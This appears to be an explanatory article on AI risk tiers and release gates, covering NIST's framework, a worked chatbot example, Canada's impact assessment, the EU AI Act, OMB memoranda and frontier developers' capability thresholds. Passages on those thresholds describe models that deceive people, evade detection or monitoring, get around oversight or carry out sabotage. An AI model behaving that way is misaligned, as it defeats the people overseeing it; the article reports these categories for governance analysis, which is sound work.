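# Risk Tiers, Release Gates and Mitigation Plans for AI Systems

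## How a risk assessment becomes a release decision

AI risk management is the practice of working out what harm an AI system could do, reducing that harm, and deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough for the system to go ahead. Banks apply it to software that scores loan applicants, employers to tools that rank job candidates, and AI developers to the large language models they train. Usually, an organisation first lists the ways a system could cause harm and estimates how serious each one is. It then assigns the system to a risk tier, a level with set requirements. Next, it takes measures against the harms and estimates the risk that is left. It brings the result to a release gate, where a named person or body must approve the system before anyone deploys it or develops it further.

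In the United States, a common reference for these steps is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023.

### Hazard, risk and response

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a chatbot's tendency to make up answers. Likelihood is the chance that the harm occurs, and severity is how bad it would be. Risk combines the two. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines it as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The same hazard can therefore carry very different risks in different settings. A chatbot that invents facts could do far more damage in a pharmacy than in a fantasy game.

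Many organisations rate risks with numbers or colours. In a companion Playbook (reproduced on myctrl.tools), NIST suggests red-amber-green scales, or multiplying likelihood by impact, and recommends using one scale for all of an organisation's AI systems. Multiplication is convenient but crude. If likelihood and impact are each rated from one to five, a near-certain nuisance (5 × 1) and a very unlikely disaster (1 × 5) both score five, and most people would not want a manager to treat them alike.

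Inherent risk is the risk a system poses before any mitigations, which are measures that make a harm less likely or less severe. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the mitigations are in place. It makes sense to set the tier by inherent risk, because the tier determines how closely reviewers will examine the mitigations. If the tier were set by residual risk, a system would get a lighter review because of mitigations that no reviewer had yet examined.

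An organisation can respond to a risk in four ways. It can avoid the risk by dropping the feature or the project, reduce it through mitigations, transfer it to someone else through insurance, a warranty or a contract, or accept it. Transfer usually moves the financial cost without reducing the harm, so a customer whose medical details leak is no better off if the company is insured.

### Models, systems and the companies behind them

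A model is a trained component, such as a large language model that takes in text and predicts what comes next. A system is the product people use. It includes the model, its instructions, the data it can access, any filters, and the interface, such as a screen or phone line. One model can be part of thousands of systems. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a supplement on generative AI, distinguishes model- or system-level risks from risks specific to a particular use, and notes that they may need different mitigations.

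The developer builds the model or system, and the deployer puts it to use. When these are separate companies, the developer often does not know how customers will use the system, as NIST observes, and the deployer may not realise that its particular use carries risks the developer never considered. The developer may also not share its risk measurements, or may measure things of little help to the deployer. NIST says everyone involved shares responsibility, which is reasonable but does not settle who has to fix a given fault.

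### A customer-service chatbot

Suppose an electricity supplier wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about bills, tariffs and refunds. It does not train a model. It pays a developer for access to one, and connects it to its own help pages and customer accounts. (The supplier is imaginary, and so are its scales and figures.)

Staff begin by listing the hazards. They take two from the twelve risks in NIST's generative AI supplement: confabulation, which means false content stated with confidence, and the leakage of personal data. They add two of their own. The chatbot might go offline, and it might pay refunds wrongly if it issues them by itself, as the project team would like.

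They score each risk from 1 to 5 on likelihood and on severity. Likelihood depends on the share of questions that lead to the harm: 1 means below 0.1%, 2 up to 1%, 3 up to 5%, 4 up to 20%, and 5 anything higher. Severity runs from inconvenience to lasting harm. Under company policy, a score of 15 or more is high, 6 to 14 is medium, and anything less is low. A system takes the tier of its worst inherent risk. The supplier will tolerate residual risk only if no score is above 6 after mitigation. It set this acceptance criterion in advance, which follows NIST's advice on generative AI, in the copy held by the Secure Controls Framework, to establish minimum thresholds and review them as part of the "go/no-go" decision on deployment.

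| Risk | Inherent risk (likelihood × severity) | Response | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer about a bill or refund | 4 × 3 = 12 | Reduce | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Customer sees someone else's data | 2 × 5 = 10 | Reduce; transfer part of the cost | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Chatbot pays a refund wrongly | 3 × 4 = 12 | Avoid | None |
| Chatbot goes offline | 3 × 1 = 3 | Accept | 3 × 1 = 3 |

The worst inherent score is 12, so the chatbot is in the medium tier. The company therefore requires a written mitigation plan, a test by people who did not build the chatbot, and approval from the director of customer service.

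Reducing wrong answers takes most of the team's work. The testers put 2,000 past customer questions to the unmitigated chatbot, and it gets 160 (8%) wrong. The team then restricts it to approved help pages, and errors fall to 30 (1.5%). That still scores 3 × 3 = 9 and fails the criterion, so the team also routes every disputed bill and refund request to a human. Errors fall to 8 (0.4%), which scores 6 and passes. Two errors in 500 questions would also be 0.4%, but with a sample that small, the true rate could easily be above 1%, which would score 9.

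The data leak needs a different kind of evidence. The team makes customers sign in and has ordinary software fetch only the relevant record, so the model never receives anyone else's. This access control is the basis for giving the leak a likelihood score of 1, the lowest. A test of 2,000 questions with no leaks could not justify that score by itself, because a true leak rate of about 0.15% could still produce that result. The supplier also buys insurance against a breach, which protects its finances but does not change the score.

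The supplier drops the refund feature. The general reasoning behind this choice appears in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued for its examiners in November 2026. The title is the federal government's new term for AI. The framework does not bind banks, but it suggests that they classify a use of AI by its potential consequences, how much agency they hand over and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. For example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists further factors, including whether a decision is reversible and how sensitive the data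 are.

At the gate, the director has the plan, the test results and residual scores of 6, 5 and 3. All of the scores meet the criterion, and she approves the release on the condition that staff check 2,000 answers a month and switch the chatbot off if more than 1% are wrong. If the team had stopped after its first mitigation, she would have had to refuse. She should probably also ask how many wrong answers to expect each month. If customers ask the chatbot 100,000 questions a month, an error rate of 0.4% means about 400 wrong answers, which the score of 6 doesn't show. She would then have to judge whether 400 is tolerable, because calculation can't settle that.

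### What NIST asks for

*AI RMF Core* (2023), the practical chapter of NIST's guide, divides AI risk management into four broad functions. *Govern* covers policies and responsibilities, and makes executives answerable for decisions about risk. *Map* establishes what the system is for, who might be affected and how much risk the organisation will tolerate. *Measure* covers testing, and includes showing that residual risk stays within that tolerance. *Manage* covers acting on the findings. Users of the framework may take the functions in almost any order, though NIST expects most to start with *Map* once governance is in place.

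The framework has two decision points. After mapping, an organisation should know enough to make an initial "go/no-go" decision about whether to design, develop or deploy the system at all. Later, under MANAGE 1.1, it also uses the test results to determine whether the system achieves its intended purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. NIST's Playbook page *Manage* adds that AI may be the wrong solution to a problem, and that an organisation should formally weigh the risks against the benefits. The electricity supplier, for example, could ask whether a better search box on its help pages would be enough.

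MANAGE 1.3 calls for organisations to plan and document how they will respond to the risks they rank as high priority, with options that include mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting each risk. The Playbook suggests naming the teams and resources that will carry out each response. MANAGE 1.4 calls for organisations to document the residual risks to end users and to "downstream acquirers" (organisations that obtain the system from someone else). NIST suggests marking which risks the organisation has accepted, transferred or only minimally mitigated, and telling those downstream about known limitations.

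NIST defines residual risk inconsistently. In its chapter on terms, NIST defines it as the risk remaining after treatment, but in MANAGE 1.4 as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Read literally, the second definition would exclude the chatbot's 400 wrong answers a month, because the supplier did mitigate that risk. The first definition is more useful because customers will encounter those errors whether or not someone tried to prevent them.

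The strongest passage in the framework is outside these numbered items, in the chapter on terms. NIST writes that where a system presents unacceptable risk, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. It gives three examples: significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harm is already occurring, or catastrophic risks are present. The passage covers development as well as release, so an organisation could have reason to stop work on a system that no customer has used. But NIST does not define "catastrophic" there or say who must make the decision. The closest numbered item is MANAGE 2.4, under which an organisation should have the means to deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use, and should assign responsibility for doing so.

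The framework is voluntary, as NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) states, and it does not set a level of tolerable risk. NIST leaves that to laws and sector rules where they exist, and otherwise tells organisations to define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves. Two companies could therefore follow every item in the framework and still reach opposite decisions about the same chatbot. NIST acknowledges that where people cannot yet specify a tolerance, a risk management framework may not be readily applicable.

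NIST is now revising its AI Risk Management Framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. The framework does have a set of items on workforce diversity. The passages on stopping, proceeding and residual risk cover none of the three subjects, so those deletions alone would not change them, though a full revision could. NIST had not released a new version by early December 2026, but its *AI Risk Management Framework* page announces an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

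In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI, two developers of the most capable models, began publishing their own frameworks. They probably did so partly because NIST's method starts from a context of use, and a general-purpose model has no single context. Its developer cannot map every use in advance, and some of the gravest possible harms, such as help with building a biological weapon, depend on what the model can do, whoever uses it. NIST also did not set a tolerable level of risk, so a company that wanted a fixed limit had to set its own. GovAI, a research organisation, describes these frameworks as policies meant to keep the risks of developing and deploying such models at an acceptable level. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, more companies promised to write such frameworks.

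## Tiers based on what a system is used for

Tiering by use assigns a system to a tier based on the decision it will influence and the people it will affect. It relies on the buyer's knowledge, since a government department that buys software usually knows how it will use the software even if the developer does not. The same software can fall into different tiers. For example, a program that sorts letters could route complaints about potholes, rank job applicants by their cover letters, or choose which asylum claims get a closer look. The asylum use belongs in a higher tier than the pothole use because a mistake could send someone back to danger rather than delay a repair.

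Canada's federal government works out the tier from a scored questionnaire. The European Union and the US government work mostly from lists of uses.

### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has applied to new federal systems since April 2020. (The Treasury Board is a committee of ministers that oversees federal administration, and the Secretariat is its staff.) The directive covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This includes simple rules-based software as well as machine learning. The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to make senior officials more accountable, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make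 older systems comply, writes Button, a consultancy that sells digital services to governments.

A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when it begins to design a system and again before launch, and it must publish the final version. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* currently has 65 questions about risk. Points for the answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169. The table gives the maximum for each area, with invented scores for a system that recommends whether a disabled applicant should receive a travel allowance.

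| Risk area | What the questions cover | Maximum | Travel allowance system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, vulnerable groups served, legal authority | 22 | 12 |
| System | Capabilities, who built it, who is accountable | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | The kind of decision it makes or supports | 8 | 8 |
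| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income, and how reversible they are | 52 | 28 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, quality | 55 | 30 |
| Total | | 169 | 96 |

The total of 96 is 57% of the maximum. That puts the allowance system in Level III, "high impact", the third of four levels.

The weights are open to criticism because low scores for data and design can offset severe effects on people. Data carries more points than impact. A system with the worst possible answers on the decision and its impact, and no points anywhere else, would score 60, or 36%, and fall in Level II, although a real system is unlikely to score zero in the other four areas.

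### What each level requires

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the 2025 amendments, contains the following requirements. The percentages come from the current questionnaire.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
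| Notice to the public | Plain-language notice | Plain-language notice | Notice that also points to a published explanation | Notice that also points to a published explanation |
| Final decision | System may decide; staff can override it | System may decide; staff can override it | Human | Human |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

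The assistant deputy minister is responsible for the programme that will use the system, and the deputy head is the department's most senior official. Reviewers can come from another government body, a university, a non-governmental organisation or a contractor. The department must publish their review, or a plain-language summary of it, before launch. From Level II upwards, it must also explain the main factors behind the decision to anyone refused a benefit. At Levels III and IV, staff need recurring training that covers the technical side of the system.

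The 2023 text of the directive matches the draft on peer review, on human decisions at Levels III and IV, and on who approves systems at those two levels. It is less strict at the lower levels, requiring no notice at Level I and specifying no approver for Levels I and II. Button describes a stricter rule for Level II than the draft does, with deputy ministers required to personally authorise those systems too.

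For the travel allowance, Level III means that an outside expert reviews the system, an official makes every final decision, and the deputy head has to approve the launch.

### How documented mitigations can lower the level

The questionnaire's other 41 questions cover mitigations and are worth up to 77 points. Consultation accounts for 10 of these points, and measures on data quality, procedural fairness (such as audit trails and a way to appeal) and privacy account for the other 67. A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 points deducts 15% from its raw impact score, and one that earns less deducts nothing.

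Suppose the allowance team earns 58 mitigation points, or 75%. The system's score stays at 96, so it remains in Level III. The team then adds an audit trail and writes down its appeals process, which brings it to 62 points, just over the 61.6 it needs. It can now deduct 14.4 from 96, leaving 81.6. That is 48% of 169, so the system moves to Level II.

Under the draft's rules, deducting those four points removes the requirement for a human to make the final decision and lets the assistant deputy minister approve the system without going to the deputy head. This is perverse because the department avoids a strong mitigation by documenting weaker ones. The deduction also gives credit for measures that no outside reviewer has examined yet.

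Because the deduction is a fixed 15%, no system can drop more than one level, and only raw scores between about 86 and 99 can fall from Level III to Level II. But the cut-off is abrupt, since a department gets the full 15% with at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points and nothing with 61. In a Public Services and Procurement Canada assessment under an older version of the questionnaire, the deduction lowered a raw score of 54 to a current score of 46, in Level II.

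### Prohibited and high-risk uses in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts systems by use, without adding up points. Article 5 prohibits some uses whatever mitigations a company offers. They include social scoring, predicting from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime, and inferring employees' or students' emotions other than for medical or safety reasons. These bans have applied since February 2025. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law passed in 2026, extends them to systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

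High-risk uses, the tier below prohibited ones, are legal but come with duties. Annex III of the Act lists stand-alone uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and critical infrastructure. The letter-sorting program would therefore be high-risk when it ranks job applicants but not when it routes complaints about potholes. AI can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

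Annex III systems are exempt from the high-risk tier if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption. The provider, usually the developer, decides whether a system qualifies and must document its reasoning, so the EU too relies on self-assessment.

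Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must first identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must then eliminate or reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, control those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers the information and, where appropriate, the training they need. It must test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

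The requirement to judge the overall risk is stricter than the electricity supplier's rule in the first section, which would approve any chatbot with no individual score above 6. A system with twenty small risks could pass that test and still be unacceptable as a whole. But the Act does not put a number on "acceptable", and the provider makes the judgement. The provider's records of the process go into the technical documentation that the Act requires.

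The high-risk rules do not bind providers yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants therefore has an extra 16 months to comply with Article 9.

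The Omnibus takes machinery out of the full high-risk regime, and the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change, gives 2 August 2028 as the intended date for these requirements as well. General-purpose models have their own rules under the Act because their tier does not depend on a single use.

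### "High-impact" uses in US federal agencies

The Biden and Trump administrations each issued a memorandum on how federal agencies may use AI, and both memoranda set minimum risk management practices. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace both to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the current memorandum, M-25-21, in April 2025. The memorandum has one demanding tier, called high-impact AI. A use belongs in this tier if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, privacy, health, safety, and access to housing, credit, jobs or government services. OMB also presumes 15 categories of use to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying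 criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by visa applicants, detecting benefit fraud and screening candidates for federal jobs.

Having a human in the process does not automatically take a system out of the tier. But an agency can argue that its staff rely mainly on other evidence, so the AI's output is not a principal basis for their decisions. If the use is in one of the 15 categories, an official must submit that argument in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, who can overrule it at any time. The memorandum also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so Canada's directive could cover a rules-based program that refuses benefits even though the American memorandum would not.

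For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment and prepare a risk mitigation plan
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor the system for harm and for changes in how staff use it
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offer affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
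- give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate

The impact assessment compares the expected benefits with the agency's existing process and covers the data, the possible effects on the public, and the costs. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. OMB wants agencies to place responsibility for accepting risk at the "lowest appropriate level", whereas Canada sends its highest-risk systems to a committee of ministers.

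If a high-impact use does not comply with these practices, the agency "must safely discontinue" the AI function. This stop rule applies when safeguards are missing, not when harm reaches a certain level. An agency could follow all seven practices and still have a system that makes many mistakes. M-25-21 does not set an error rate at which the agency must switch off the system, so that decision would rest with the official who accepts the risk.

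The practices have two exceptions. The first is for a pilot that is limited in scale and duration and certified by the Chief AI Officer. People must be able to opt in and out where possible, and the agency must still apply the practices where practicable.

The second is a waiver. A Chief AI Officer may waive a requirement for a specific system after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first ground makes sense as risk management, since a mandatory human check could, for example, slow an emergency shut-off. The second ground allows an agency to run a system without a safeguard because it needs the system, even if the safeguard would make people safer. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and must recertify it every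 year.

Each agency must publish an inventory of its AI uses at least once a year. As far as other law and policy allow, it must also publish a summary of every waiver and of every decision that a use presumed to be high-impact is not actually high-impact, or state that it has none. The Defense Department does not have to inventory its individual uses, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices.

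Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document the minimum practices, so a gap in a 2025 inventory does not show a breach. In a 2026 inventory compiled after the deadline, the same gap should mean that the agency has a waiver, is running a certified pilot or has switched the system off. A low number of waivers does not prove compliance, because an agency that classes few systems as high-impact will need few waivers. The number of uses presumed to be high-impact that an agency has reclassified is at least as informative as the number of waivers.

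### Under-scoring and changes of use

The main objection to tiering by use is that the people who choose the tier must also meet its requirements. A Canadian team that scores its system at Level III has to find a reviewer, keep a human in every decision and persuade the deputy head to approve the system. It can avoid most of that by giving a few milder answers. The questionnaire makes this easy. The Secretariat tells departments to pick the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is sensible for the mitigation questions, because an unknown measure should earn no credit, but on the risk questions a team that has never checked its data for bias may score lower than one that checked and found a problem. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page also invites departments to use the tool as often as they need, which helps honest teams improve a design but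 also lets others see which answers would lower their level.

Defenders can point out that the answers are public, a senior official must approve them, and outside experts check them. In one case, a data science team at Canada's foreign ministry reviewed the immigration department's model for assessing some work permit applications. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* states that the reviewers' task included validating the department's own impact assessment. That is the right kind of check, because a reviewer who only tests the software could miss a misleading questionnaire.

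But peer review begins at Level II, so a team that scores its system too low and places it in Level I also avoids the reviewer who might have caught the error. The department also chooses its own reviewers, according to the Government of Canada's (2025) guide to the process. Button adds that nobody independently verifies the levels and that the directive does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, a heavy user of automated decisions. Button sells help with these assessments, so it has an interest in the subject, though it broadly favours the directive. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* also lists peer review, scope and periodic review among the directive's challenges.

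None of this shows how often departments under-score. To find out, auditors would have to rescore a sample of systems, including some in Level I, and compare the results. The published scores can't replace that check. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for two Employment Insurance tools, one that manages work scored 30 and was placed in Level I, while one that reduces a backlog scored 27 and was placed in Level II, a higher level. The most likely explanation is that the departments used different versions of the questionnaire. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* describes how the government has revised the scoring over the years.

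The method used to assign tiers can change how a hiring tool is classified. In February 2024 the Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees the directive, published an assessment of its own proposed pilot of Knockri, a system for scoring job candidates, on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*. The assessment put the pilot in Level I with a score of 28, so it needed no peer review. The EU lists software that evaluates job candidates as high-risk, and OMB presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. The low score may have been fair, because candidates could choose another procedure and challenge their results. OMB's rules might also have exempted such a pilot, but only if the Chief AI Officer certified it, whereas in Canada the score alone was enough to place it in Level I.

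Lists can miss harmful uses that the people who wrote them did not foresee, and a questionnaire can catch some of those. The best arrangement probably combines the two, so that listed uses such as hiring start at Level III regardless of their score and the questionnaire sorts everything else.

Changes of use are harder to deal with, because the original assessment may have been honest. Suppose a city buys the letter-sorting program to sort letters about potholes, and two years later another team uses it to decide which benefit appeals to hear first. All three sets of rules cover this on paper. In Canada, a department must update its assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes, and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new one after significant modifications. OMB counts a significant change of purpose or context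 as a modification that calls for reassessment. Under the EU's Act, a company that uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties.

All of these rules depend on someone noticing the change and reporting it. A central list of systems would help, as long as staff keep it current. Canada published an early version of a federal AI register in 2025. Officials assembled it from impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions, access-to-information requests and other existing records, which suggests the government did not already have a complete list of the AI it was using.

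## Tiers based on what a model can do

Tiering by capability sorts models by what they could help someone do, or could do by themselves, regardless of what their buyers intend. It suits general-purpose models, which have no single use to assess. If such a model could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, every product built on it would contain that ability, and so would a stolen copy. Developers therefore test for the ability itself. Their published frontier safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger mitigations or a halt.

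METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. The exceptions were Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. The most common thresholds concern help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. Google, Meta and Anthropic have revised their policies since this December 2025 comparison.

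### From a threat scenario to a threshold

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, sets out the derivation most fully. Meta starts from a catastrophic outcome it wants to prevent. Its staff and outside experts then write threat scenarios, which are chains of events that could cause it, and list the abilities a model would need to contribute to each one. Finally, they design tests for those abilities.

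For example, one outcome is that people with low or moderate skill acquire known biological or chemical weapons of medium impact. In one scenario, a small group of such people learns enough science to do complex laboratory work. To enable this, a model would need, among other things, PhD-level proficiency in the relevant speciality and the ability to summarise technical material for non-experts. Meta withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios while it decides how to balance transparency and security, so outsiders cannot check whether its tests cover them.

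Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, uses a similar method. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and sets the threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. If every path on Google's list requires three abilities and a model has two of them, the model is below the threshold. An attacker might find an unlisted path that needs only those two, so the threshold's reliability depends on how complete the list is.

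Developers set thresholds for only some dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for tracking a risk. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm and a way to measure the relevant capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People must be unable to cause it with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, but without frontier AI. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta's list is almost the same but has no separate condition on measurement.

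These conditions exclude harms that build up slowly or that nobody can yet test for. When OpenAI adopted them, it stopped tracking persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics, partly because much of the information needed to study these weapons is classified. A threshold that nobody can measure would be of little use, but these rules leave some grave risks without a tier because they are hard to measure. Google, by contrast, has a provisional threshold for persuasion, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

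### Four companies' levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at High significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, while a model at Critical opens a new route with no ready precedent. High generally requires safeguards before deployment and security controls during development. Critical also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI removed the framework's former "low" and "medium" levels because they played no part in how it ran the framework.

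OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, adds a second scheme, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU. It has three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and for loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In the first two areas, Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the wording of High and Critical. The loss-of-control tiers are new and mostly exploratory. At Tier 1, a model deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. At Tier 2, it roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts, and monitoring cannot reliably show whether it is escaping human control.

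The newer OpenAI framework's definition of severe harm includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the older one's starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Yet the upper two biological levels are the same in both. This suggests that a model's placement depends on the descriptions of ability and very little on the harm figures.

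The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes, calls for at least one tier that the model has not reached. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Tier 3 for cyber offence, the top tier, has the same definition as that threshold, so OpenAI would probably need a fourth tier to keep following the code.

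Google defines two kinds of capability level. At a Critical Capability Level, a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. At a Tracked Capability Level, which Google introduced in April 2026, the potential harm is significant but not severe. The Critical levels cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine learning research. The Tracked levels cover only CBRN weapons and "stealth and situational awareness", which is a model's ability to discover details of its own situation and get around basic oversight. For a model at either kind of level, Google assesses the residual risk before release. At a Critical level, Google also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough.

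Meta has three risk levels: moderate or lower, high, and critical. Its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign the level before mitigation, usually from tests on a version of the model without its safety measures. A model is rated high if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to any threat scenario. It is rated critical if continuing to develop it could do so, or if deployment could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in its planned deployment. That last condition muddles the scheme by making the level depend on whether mitigations would work, so the level no longer measures inherent risk. An official who trusts the company's filters could rate a model high when a more doubtful colleague would rate it critical.

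Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has four thresholds. They cover known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, automated research and development, and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, meaning widely trusted systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally, arguing that a company that paused by itself could leave the least careful developers to set the pace. None of the thresholds covers cyberattacks, the area in which OpenAI has rated a model Critical.

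### Biological weapons under each scheme

The table paraphrases the companies' definitions.

| Level | Ability that defines it | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Gives people with a basic relevant technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external deployment |
| OpenAI: Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole engineering or synthesis process without human intervention | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
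| Google: Tracked | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm | Mitigations, and internal approval of the residual risk before external deployment |
| Google: Critical | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Mitigations, a safety case and internal approval before external deployment, with stronger recommended security against theft |
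| Meta: high | Could, if deployed, substantially contribute to any of five chemical and biological scenarios | Tighter access to the model, and deployment only if mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Meta: critical | Could contribute to a scenario during development, or uniquely enable one in a way Meta cannot mitigate in the planned deployment | Tighter access, and further development only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels |
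| Anthropic: non-novel weapons | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | "ASL-3" protections, including filters, vetted access, security controls and testing for ways around the safeguards |
| Anthropic: novel weapons | Replaces the rare specialists that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider set of uses, and advice to policymakers on early detection |

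Suppose a model enables a biology graduate to make a known agent that could kill dozens of people but not thousands. Google would probably place it at the Tracked level. Meta might well rate it high, because one of its outcomes covers medium-impact weapons. The model also seems to fit OpenAI's description of High, which mentions known threats without giving a scale, but OpenAI could disagree based on its general definition of severe harm. The model would probably fall below both of Anthropic's thresholds, which require the potential for catastrophe.

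Suppose a model is no use to beginners but gives a well-funded team of recent PhDs the skills of a specialist they could not recruit, enabling them to develop a new pathogen. This almost exactly matches Anthropic's description of its threshold for novel weapons. OpenAI could also rate the model Critical, and Meta could rate it at least high, but Google's two CBRN levels might not cover it because they refer only to actors with low to medium resources. The companies' planned responses differ even more than their definitions. OpenAI's rule is to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, whereas Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and share its findings with policymakers.

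Labels are also hard to compare across companies. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Microsoft has four levels and considers both the user's skill and the novelty of the weapon. It rates a model High if the model helps a "medium-skilled" person, such as someone with a science education, make a known weapon, and Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. OpenAI's "novice" has a basic technical background and could be either of these people, so a customer learns little from seeing that two companies have both rated their models High.

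The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline matters because if developers compared each new model with the AI already on the market, a series of small improvements could reach a dangerous level without any single model crossing the threshold.

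### How a company places a model in a tier

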